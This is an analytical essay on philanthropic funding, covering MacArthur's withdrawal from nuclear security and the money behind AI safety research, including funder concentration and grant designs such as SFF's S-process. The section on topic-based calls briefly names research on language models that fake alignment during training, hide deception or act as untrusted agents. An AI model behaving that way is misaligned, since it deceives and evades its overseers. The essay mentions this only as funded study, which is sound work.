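MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding nuclear security, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. Valerie Chang, who headed the nuclear team, explained in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that neither the foundation's investments nor the available opportunities offered a clear path to the big bet's goal.

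The evaluation's findings explain why MacArthur gave up its goal better than they explain why it left the nuclear field. When the foundation published the evaluation, it warned that the evaluators had not assessed the wider field or grantees' work in general, and that applying their findings more broadly would be "a misuse of this report". The Arms Control Association asked in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* why the board hadn't chosen another nuclear goal with better prospects.

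Staff changes may partly explain the exit. Stasch had left in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme for nearly a decade, moved to another nuclear funder, the Ploughshares Fund, in 2020. Krepon thought that MacArthur had grown tired of the subject and that its new leaders preferred other causes. If he was right, the evaluation was more an opportunity to leave than the reason for leaving. MacArthur might well have set a new goal for a programme that had powerful supporters inside the foundation.

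The timing was also odd because Joe Biden had just won the kind of election the 2025 date depended on. The evaluators had feared that New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, would lapse, but Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it in early 2021. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year later, however, made further agreements very unlikely. The foundation's pessimism about its goal therefore looks justified, but the need for people who understood nuclear crises had grown.

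### The money before and after

The best figures on the field's income come from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) uses them to estimate that foundations and other private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues. MacArthur gave an average of about $15 million of this, or 32%, between 2014 and 2020. The evaluators' total works out to nearly $18 million a year, perhaps because they counted different grants or years. The Funders Group's figures omit anonymous donors, so MacArthur's true share could have been somewhat lower.

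MacArthur had become the largest nuclear funder in 2016. It was increasing its grants just after another large foundation, Hewlett, had left the field. Hewlett made the last grants of its own time-limited nuclear programme in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015).

MacArthur eased its departure with a final $30 million programme, which it called a capstone. It announced the last 14 grants, worth over $6 million, in August 2022 (MacArthur Foundation, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees*, 2022) and scheduled its last payments for the end of 2023.

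The main new donor was Longview Philanthropy, which expected to give about $10 million a year. The table shows what Toma's figures imply if Longview gave that much and other donors kept their giving the same.

| Period | MacArthur | Longview's new programme | Other donors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for 2014–2020 | $15 million | – | $32 million | $47 million |
| Closing grants, to 2023 | $10 million | $10 million | $32 million | $52 million |
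| From 2024 | – | $10 million | $32 million | $42 million |

On these figures, Longview would replace two-thirds of MacArthur's money, and the field would lose about 11% of its income instead of 32%. This was a forecast from June 2022, so it doesn't show how much of the gap donors had filled by 2026. But the field had less money by November 2024, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024).

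Other donors offered limited help. Ploughshares said it would offer the field's organisations services and flexible funding, and the Skoll Foundation said it had no plans to change its nuclear grants. Toma hoped that donors would also spend more on politics, and praised the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed five months later. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Singaporean investor Temasek have since helped form a coalition of nuclear donors. However, its money is for expanding nuclear power (Chief Investment Officer, *Rockefeller Foundation, Temasek Aim to Increase Philanthropic Support for Nuclear Energy*), so it does little for research on weapons policy.

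The total also doesn't show differences between recipients. MacArthur funded several organisations that had few other major donors, and Longview had no particular reason to choose the same ones. Longview's view of the field was also not entirely new, because one of the two people leading its programme, Carl Robichaud, had previously run Carnegie's nuclear grants and worked with MacArthur on the two foundations' joint pledge.

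### What happened to the grantees

MacArthur told grantees in the first half of 2021 that it would leave nuclear security. It was giving the Arms Control Association $400,000 a year, a quarter of a budget that supported 11.5 full-time staff. If the association had not replaced the money and had cut everything equally, it would have lost about three posts. Tierney (2021), in *'A big blow'*, told supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that the center stood to lose $335,000 a year from a budget of about $1.2 million.

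Both organisations published these figures while asking for donations, so they had reason to emphasise the danger. In early 2024 Tierney told Inside Philanthropy that his organisation was "very stable" and would adjust, but Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said the exit was already proving disruptive.

The *Bulletin* was one of the organisations that MacArthur helped most as it left the field. The MacArthur Foundation's *$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field* also lists the Carnegie Endowment, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Stimson Center, and research centres at Harvard and the Middlebury Institute. Ten core organisations shared $12.8 million in flexible support. The big bet had funded 88 organisations, and many of the others got a smaller closing grant or one for a specific project.

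ORS Impact also evaluated the programme as it closed, using interviews with grantees, donors and other experts conducted between December 2022 and July 2024. Nearly half of the ten core organisations had found some replacement money. A couple thought they or the field were in crisis, most were anxious but hopeful, and a couple were confident. The ten organisations were well known and had received the most help, so others probably fared worse.

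MacArthur gave $5.5 million to 13 organisations to bring new people into the field, especially young people, women and people of colour. A few of these organisations told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. This is only their impression, but it makes sense, because an organisation short of money will often protect its established experts, and a young researcher with other options has little reason to wait for the next donor.

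MacArthur also spent $4.3 million on scholars who questioned deterrence theory, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents nuclear attack. This was the most exploratory part of the closing programme, and two years was too short for much rigorous research. The scholars had built a network and started projects, but many were still working on their studies when the evaluators reported. They had to find another donor before they had much to show.

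Toma had predicted with "very high confidence" that MacArthur's departure would cause a massive and possibly irreversible loss of talent. The summary of the 2024 evaluation gives no number for jobs lost or research abandoned. Its findings suggest that the field had less money and fewer newcomers but had not collapsed.

### Discipline or impatience?

There are good arguments for MacArthur's decision to leave. The foundation behaved well by Paul Brest's standards for outcome-oriented philanthropy. It set a goal, paid outsiders to assess its progress, published an unflattering report and acted on it, which few foundations do. John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch, said that a foundation that never ends programmes can't respond to new problems or fund different people. Even Toma, who regretted the exit, thought that some donors kept weak organisations on "philanthropic life-support" out of habit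 or loyalty.

The foundation also left considerately, giving grantees nearly three years between the announcement and the last payments. That was longer than the two years of funding the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave scientists who failed a review.

Krepon objects that MacArthur was measuring the wrong thing, because "in this field, what doesn't happen is as important as what happens". On this view, the foundation was paying to keep experts ready, as a town pays for a fire brigade even in years without fires.

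A five-year review suits this kind of work badly. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a crisis in which the experts' advice would be worth $200 million. Keeping them ready is then worth an average of $20 million a year, more than MacArthur was spending. But there is a 59% chance that no such crisis will occur in five years, in which case a reviewer who looked only for results would conclude that the money had achieved nothing.

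This argument would justify funding useless experts as well as useful ones. Nobody can observe the wars that arms control prevented, and Krepon goes too far when he calls each of MacArthur's annual grant budgets a success because no nuclear war followed. A donor that accepts his view still needs a way to judge whether the experts it funds are useful.

The 2020 evaluation contains evidence that American officials found the grantees useful. A representative of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, had asked for one of the unofficial dialogues with Russia. Officials had also sometimes used grantees' talks on Iran and North Korea to pass unofficial messages and questions to the other side. MacArthur could have judged its grantees without requiring a treaty by 2030, by looking at how often officials sought their help, how quickly they could respond, and whether they were training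 successors.

Giving up the goal was therefore reasonable, and the foundation should probably have done so sooner, when Trump's election removed most of the opportunities the goal depended on. But leaving the field was justified only if the money would do more good elsewhere. That may be true, but ORS Impact was never asked to compare nuclear policy with climate change or any other cause.

At least 17 funders gave $1 million or more a year to nuclear work in the period before the exit, and most were small enough to have left without putting many organisations at risk. MacArthur's deadline mattered because its grantees had few other sources of funding. Its staff later told the evaluators that a foundation should start a programme with a concrete plan for ending it. MacArthur had said that its big bets were temporary, but it ended this one earlier than planned, after grantees had spent decades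 learning to expect another grant.

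## Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through unintended behavior or misuse. It includes technical work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and studying how they produce answers, and research on how companies and governments should control AI.

Most philanthropic money for AI safety research comes from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, through a grantmaker called Coefficient Giving. In 2025 Coefficient supplied roughly 72% of what the field's main funders gave, a considerably larger share than the MacArthur Foundation had in nuclear security. Its share is probably falling, because people and institutions that own stakes in AI companies have begun to give. It is also much smaller if the count includes research that AI companies pay for themselves,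 although outside researchers can't apply for most of that money.

### From occasional gifts to one large donor

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent less than that in 2017, about $9 million. Some later gifts came from cryptocurrency fortunes, and recipients could not plan on getting another. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

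Moskovitz and Tuna were the first to give large sums year after year. They started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, and its partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which gave about $73 million to AI safety in 2022. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to attract other donors, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, an AI news site whose main funder is Coefficient. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes Coefficient supports. Its grants for all causes since 2014 total more than $8 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

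Coefficient's AI grants have grown fast. Its technical safety team gave about $40 million in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a single grant of $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. That is slightly more than all the other main funders combined gave in 2025, going by the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from Manifund, an online funding platform.

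For most of this period the main alternative to Coefficient was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who has given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019. SFF granted $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. An organisation that Coefficient turned down could therefore try a second large donor, but one with less than a tenth of Coefficient's money.

### What FTX promised, paid and took back

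In 2022 the field briefly seemed likely to gain a third major funder, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. The fund opened that February and said it hoped to give at least $100 million within the year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. By September it had committed about $160 million. Its published grants for AI safety came to roughly $32 million by August, nearly half of what Open Philanthropy gave the field in the whole year. Researchers probably received less than that, because the fund may not have paid every grant it announced.

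FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Some grantees never received money they had already planned to spend. Others had received money they might have to return, because a bankruptcy estate can reclaim certain payments the company made before it failed. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects in the field, agreed to repay about $27 million. The Alignment Research Center, which works on technical safety, said it would return a grant of $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy gave the center the same amount that November, so the center went from having two large funders to depending more heavily on Open Philanthropy.

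FTX had also been an early investor in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a platform for trading private shares, reports that the FTX estate sold a stake of roughly 8% in 2024 for $884 million. The proceeds, which went towards repaying FTX's creditors, would have funded more than a decade of AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy's 2022 rate.

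### The end of a fund for small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund funded people whom the large donors rarely dealt with directly. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000, often to individuals. It gave away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Manifund reports that the fund's departing managers partly blamed friction within their host institution over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. The fund had about $3.7 million left. Most of it was for existing applicants, and about $900,000 went to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

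Someone who needs $20,000 to try an idea can still get it. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by the start of November 2026, nearly all of them that year. They were worth $9.15 million, more than the Long-Term Future Fund typically gave in a year. But $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot has raised is general support from Coefficient, which also transferred its own programme for people changing careers to BlueDot. The Long-Term Future Fund wasn't fully independent either, as about 40% of its income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

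### Wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic

The newest donors' wealth comes from the companies whose products safety researchers study. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns a large part of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. If it still holds about a quarter, its stake would be worth over $300 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers model safety, biological and cyber threats, and the effects of AI on young people. By November it hadn't published a list of the grants.

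Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, breaking SpaceX's June record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Three groups of Anthropic shares could eventually pay for charitable work. The table draws on *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) and shows each group's value at the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

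| Shares | Approximate value | Obstacles to spending it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for giving, and few details of who will decide |
| Employees' pledges, with the company's matching shares | $70 billion | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | The founders can change their minds, and can't sell most of their shares for up to a year |

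These values change with the share price. The first two groups together lost about $12 billion between the first day of trading and the following Monday, more than six times what the main AI safety funders expected to give in all of 2026. The founders' pledges roughly tripled on paper in nine months, although the founders gave away no more shares. Transformer calculated that the pledges were worth $37.8 billion at Anthropic's February valuation. They were worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), and $112 billion at the listing price.

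Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. But the founders shouldn't have much reason to break them to keep control of the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* explains that they can part with up to 98% of their ordinary stock before losing their say over that share. The founders also won't be short of cash while they wait. Each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the listing, which at the final price would bring the seven of them nearly $2 billion before tax, about as much as the whole field expects from its main funders this year.

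Transformer quotes an argument that this money is safer than FTX's, because a court wouldn't reclaim donated shares that employees had earned honestly, even if the AI industry crashed. That seems right for money already given, but an organisation could still be hurt if it hired staff expecting a gift that then shrank or never came, as happened to some FTX grantees.

Nobody knows how much of this wealth will go to AI safety research. Several of Anthropic's founders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has supported AI safety for years. But charities working on poverty and animal welfare are hoping for the same money. Anthropic's early commitments include $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for fellowships at nonprofits and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. None of this is for safety research as people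 in the field use the term. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That estimate covers every cause and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and OpenAI may not list its shares before 2027.

### Measuring the concentration

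Funder concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from a few independent decision-makers. A common measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the funders' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 with one funder, 5,000 with two equal funders (50² + 50²), and close to zero with many small ones. Manifund's figures, in millions of dollars, allow a rough calculation for AI safety.

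| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
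| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |
| Index | 5,400 | 3,300 |

On these figures, AI safety funding went from slightly more concentrated than a field with two equal funders to about as concentrated as a field with three. The 2025 result is fairly solid. About $85 million of Coefficient's $409 million came from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and excluding that money lowers Coefficient's share only to 67%. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, has no entry for 2025, although it gave out over $30 million in its first 18 months. Adding $20 million for Astralis would lower Coefficient's share to 70%.

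Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a prominent critic of the AI safety movement, puts Coefficient's share at 71%, almost the same as the 2025 figure here. That a critic and a sympathetic source agree suggests neither is distorting the picture much, but their estimates aren't independent, because anyone counting these grants has to rely heavily on Coefficient's own published lists. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, was more cautious, writing in January 2025 that over half of the field's philanthropic funding came from Good Ventures.

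The 2026 column is much less reliable. Coefficient's $1 billion is its planned spending on all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. By the start of November, its two relevant funds had listed $287 million in grants for the year. Manifund identifies at least another $240 million that was missing from the lists, including the grant to Resolution. If the resulting $527 million were all that Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2026, its share would be 38% and the index about 2,150. Both figures are probably too low, because the year wasn't over and Coefficient often publishes grants late.

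Coefficient's share could be higher, because other entries are uncertain. Manifund's figure of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, and the foundation hadn't named any recipients. Without it, Coefficient's share would be 62% and the index about 4,200. The $200 million figure for Longview comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down.

Some money also appears twice. Coefficient pays for part of BlueDot's grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform, nearly a third of everything Manifund moved that year. These sums are too small to change the result. Coefficient's share seems to be falling, but for 2026 it could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

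### The people behind the funds

One person can pay for several funds. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor to SFF's main round, the first that SFF had run for more than one funder. Of the $63 million in recommended grants, Moskovitz is supplying $29 million and Tallinn $34 million. Both also promised money to Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which donors share a panel of evaluators. Moskovitz offered about $5 million for its first round, and Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it.

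Moskovitz and Tuna account for about $1,034 million, or 56% of the 2026 total, and Tallinn for about $44 million, when these sums are grouped by donor and all of Coefficient's money is attributed to the couple. This grouping raises the index from 3,300 to about 3,500. It slightly overstates the couple's share because Coefficient has some other donors, but it could also understate their share because Longview and several other funds don't publish full donor lists.

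Regrouping grants by donor matters more for particular applicants than for the total. An organisation with grants from both Coefficient and SFF used to have two separate donors. In 2026, nearly half of its SFF grant might come from Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient. SFF's evaluators still make their own recommendations, so his money arguably gives the field a second judgment about what to fund. But if he lost his fortune or his interest in AI, both grants would be at risk.

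For the same reason, new donors don't necessarily bring new decision-makers. Coefficient now seeks outside donors who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview and others also advise rich people on where to give. If Anthropic's founders spent 5% of their $112 billion pledge on AI safety, evenly over ten years, that would be $560 million a year, about as much as the main funders gave in 2025. Adding this to the 2026 figures would have very different effects depending on who chose the grants.

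| Who chooses the grants | Coefficient's share of decisions | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven founders separately | 41% | 2,000 |
| One new foundation for all seven | 41% | 2,500 |
| Coefficient, on the founders' behalf | 65% | 4,400 |

In the last case, the field would have seven more billionaires but be more concentrated than before they arrived. Berger seems aware of the problem. According to KSL, he said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Astralis has distanced itself further from the industry by taking no money from the major AI companies or their employees.

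### Counting companies, governments and universities

The count so far covers only philanthropy, but AI companies also produce some of the best-known safety research. None of the largest is known to publish its safety spending. Judging by rough headcounts and salaries, the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, probably cost a total of $20 million to $50 million a year in 2023. That estimate is now badly out of date, because the companies have grown enormously and safety experiments on large models need a lot of computing power.

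Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Much of that pays for running Claude for customers, but even a small share spent on safety research could exceed the budget of every philanthropic funder except Coefficient and perhaps one or two others. At the first-half rate, 1% of a year's spending would be $179 million, nearly three times what SFF expects to give in 2026.

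Public spending is easier to find but is spread across separate programmes. The British government put an initial £100 million into the team that became its AI Security Institute, which mostly tests models. The institute's Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, has over £27 million, though some of that comes from AI companies and from philanthropic funders already counted. In October 2026 Nvidia, which makes AI chips, promised $250 million worth of computing power over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. In the United States, AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year. The NSF also ran a $20 million safety programme in 2023 and 2024, with $5 million of that coming from Open Philanthropy.

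University spending is even harder to count. Universities pay the salaries of professors who work partly on safety, and of many more who study neighbouring subjects, such as making image recognition reliable, which may or may not belong in the total. The next table therefore uses an assumed round figure of $200 million a year for governments and universities together. It also includes three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on the assumption that each has a computing bill like Anthropic's and spends the same percentage of it on safety research.

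| What the total includes | Total for 2026 | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|
| The main philanthropic funders | $1.9 billion | 54% |
| Governments and universities as well | $2.1 billion | 49% |
| Also three companies, at 1% of computing costs | $2.6 billion | 39% |
| The same three companies, at 5% | $4.7 billion | 21% |

The last two rows are guesses about spending, excluding salaries, that only the companies could confirm. Even so, they show that one donor pays for most philanthropically funded AI safety research but could easily be paying for less than half of the research in the field as a whole.

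The widest total best shows who pays for existing safety research. But it overstates the funding open to a researcher at a nonprofit or in a small independent group, because companies spend their safety budgets on their own staff and models. She could take a job at a company, but her employer would have a commercial interest in the results, and she would usually need its agreement to change subject. If she wants to stay independent and Coefficient turns her down, the philanthropic total is a much better guide to how much other money there is.

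## How AI safety grants are designed and what they invite

Applicants for philanthropic AI safety grants can answer a call on listed topics, pitch a new organisation, enter a competition in which outside evaluators divide a donor's money, or ask for a few thousand dollars and get an answer within a week. Most of these routes leave grantees freer to change their research questions than the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges did, but few promise money for more than three years. The largest funder thinks transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within a few years. That weakens the case for long grants but doesn't remove it.

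### Project grants and a ten-year centre

The Future of Life Institute used Elon Musk's money to run the field's first large grant competition in 2015. Its reviewers picked 37 projects from nearly 300 applications, and the institute gave them about $7 million in total for up to three years' work. Applicants proposed their own research questions. The average grant was just under $200,000, enough to employ a junior researcher for a year or two but not to replace a professor's other funding. Like Warren Weaver's project grants, these grants suited academics who already had secure posts and could take up a new subject at little risk.

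The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, instead gave £10 million over ten years for a centre at Cambridge on the future of intelligence, which opened in 2016 and set its own research agenda. By the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022, a ten-year project with fixed methods would probably have been out of date, but a centre can change its questions as the technology changes.

The Future of Life Institute has since moved away from open research competitions. Manifund lists eight grants from it in 2025, totalling $7.08 million, which is similar to the 2015 total but went to far fewer recipients. The institute has paused its PhD fellowships, and its only open programme pays people who make media about AI safety.

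### Calls with a list of topics

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced that it expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical research in 21 areas. Applicants first submitted a statement of up to 300 words. Grants could fund computing credits, a new organisation, or a single project, typically lasting six months to two years.

Most of the areas involved experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers could test whether a model pretends during training to share its developers' aims, look inside models for signs of deception, or find ways to limit the harm an untrusted model could do. A few areas were more theoretical, and one was for "moonshots" for aligning systems far more capable than people. The list had no separate area for failures involving many interacting AI systems or for the mathematical theory of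 agents. Researchers working on those subjects would have had to present their research as conceptual work or a moonshot.

The $40 million planned for the call was less than a third of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants for 2025. Unless it spent far more on the call than planned, most of that year's money reached researchers in other ways, usually because staff had sought them out. The call's list of 21 research areas may still have influenced researchers it didn't fund, because a doctoral student choosing a topic could see what the field's largest funder wanted.

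Other funders' lists fill some of the gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers £50,000 to £1 million for work in subjects including complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, joined Google DeepMind and others in a 2026 call on multi-agent safety, with grants of up to $1 million over one to two years. It also offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*. Applicants to calls like these may wait a long time for a decision. Schmidt Sciences promised decisions on two of its 2026 calls by the end of summer but had announced no winners by November.

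Kyle Myers found that NIH's targeted calls for proposals mostly attracted scientists whose work was already close to the topic. AI safety researchers might move further from their current work, because they usually need less equipment and have fewer other funders.

### Paying for whole organisations

Coefficient's largest grants go to organisations rather than topics. For example, it gave $160 million to Resolution, a new group led by Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute when it launched the Alignment Project. Resolution plans to use mathematics, experiments and AI systems to find more reliable ways of making AI behave as intended. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant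 only six weeks after the first conversation.

These conditions concern Resolution's spending rather than its discoveries, whereas a Gates milestone could require a vaccine to survive heat. Resolution can receive all its money even if its main ideas fail, and it counts evidence of why the problem is hard as a useful result. Both should encourage exploration. But the conditions also favour growth. If Irving decided that the problem needed only eight people thinking for five years, Resolution would probably have to give up the extra $52 million.

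Resolution may face more pressure to show results when it seeks its next grant. Coefficient is its only funder for now, and Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it can "demonstrate success". It has announced no end date for the current grant, but the base funding would last about three years if it spent $35 million a year.

That is roughly the annual rate of another recent grant, which gave Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Redwood studies how to use AI systems safely even if the systems are trying to cause harm. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) presents both as cases in which its staff encouraged a grantee to make bigger plans. Such a funder lets the grantee choose its research questions but still influences the choice, because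 a group with a large staff and computing budget will tend to choose work that can use them.

Coefficient also looks for people to start new organisations. In December 2025, Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that Coefficient received no promising applications for most of the work it wanted done. His examples included policy work in neglected countries and better model specifications, the documents that describe how a company's AI should behave. In September 2026, Coefficient launched a call for founders with a list of initiatives it would like to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have incident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. The comparison suggests that Coefficient wants both institutions that check AI companies and laboratories that study AI.

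Founders can propose an approach that isn't on the list, but Coefficient Giving automatically rejects proposals that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes grants of $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation over 18 to 36 months, and $20 million to $200 million or more for the largest plans.

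The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German technology investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026, is closer to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) in that it backs people instead of set projects. It asks for a proposal of one to three pages. Beckers has committed €50 million to be spent over three to seven years, but that period is not the length of each grant. Grants range from initial research costs to several years of support for an organisation.

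### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses what it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process", to let one strong supporter get a project funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve evaluators advised the donor Jaan Tallinn. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Each evaluator estimates how valuable the first dollar would be to an applicant and how that value falls as the applicant gets more.
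2. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
3. The donor makes similar estimates for the evaluators, stating how much he values letting each of them direct the first dollar, and how that value falls as they direct more.
4. A computer program hands out the money in small steps. At each step it picks the evaluator whose next dollar the donor values most, and gives the money to the applicant that this evaluator then values most.
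5. The donor makes any final adjustments.

Suppose a donor has $400,000, two evaluators and three applicants, and the program hands out $100,000 at a time. The table shows how much each person values each successive $100,000.

| Whose estimate, and for what | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A: laboratory | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Evaluator A: theorist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
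| Evaluator A: policy group | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluator B: laboratory | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluator B: theorist | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluator B: policy group | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Donor: money that A directs | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Donor: money that B directs | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The donor's highest values are 10 and 8, both for A, so A directs the first $200,000 and gives it all to the laboratory. The next highest is 7, for B, who gives $100,000 to the theorist. A gives the last $100,000 to the laboratory as well. The theorist gets funded even though A sees no value in her work. The policy group gets nothing, although both evaluators quite like it.

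A committee that averaged the two evaluators' scores would also have given the laboratory $300,000, but it would have chosen the policy group over the theorist, because the policy group's first $100,000 would have scored 5 and the theorist's only 4. The S-process is therefore better suited to unusual research, provided that one trusted evaluator likes it.

SFF's 2025 grants show the same pattern. SFF divided its evaluators into a Main Track of six people and two tracks of three, one concerned with freedom and the other with fairness. Of the $1.61 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $1.56 million came from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. SFF also includes an imaginary evaluator that averages everyone's estimates, which helps applicants with broad but moderate support. This average accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR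 AI, a research nonprofit.

The process rewards applicants who can justify a large request. Suppose an evaluator estimates that the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the applicant could use. Suppose also that the money runs out when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. An applicant who could use $200,000 would get $100,000. If she persuaded the evaluator that she could use $400,000, she would get $200,000.

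SFF mostly gives general support and publishes no end dates for its grants. But 28% of the money it recommended in 2025, including $1.39 million of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's total, depended on recipients finding other donors. SFF hoped this condition would make grantees more independent. The condition may also favour work that is easy to explain to the public, which the most exploratory research often isn't.

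The donor keeps considerable influence because he decides how much weight each evaluator gets. Shapira (2026), an evaluator that year, told potential applicants in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that what gets funded "all comes down to Jaan's philanthropic priorities". Evaluators also have little time to find overlooked talent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate every exciting application, so he had to rely on rules of thumb.

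### The troubled round of 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice the top of its estimate. SFF had expected the Main Track to direct $10 million to $20 million, most of the money, but the three Freedom Track evaluators directed $31.2 million. That was about half of the total and roughly eight times the most SFF had planned for them.

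The bigger problem was that Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, refused to arrange some of the grants the evaluators had recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and delays.

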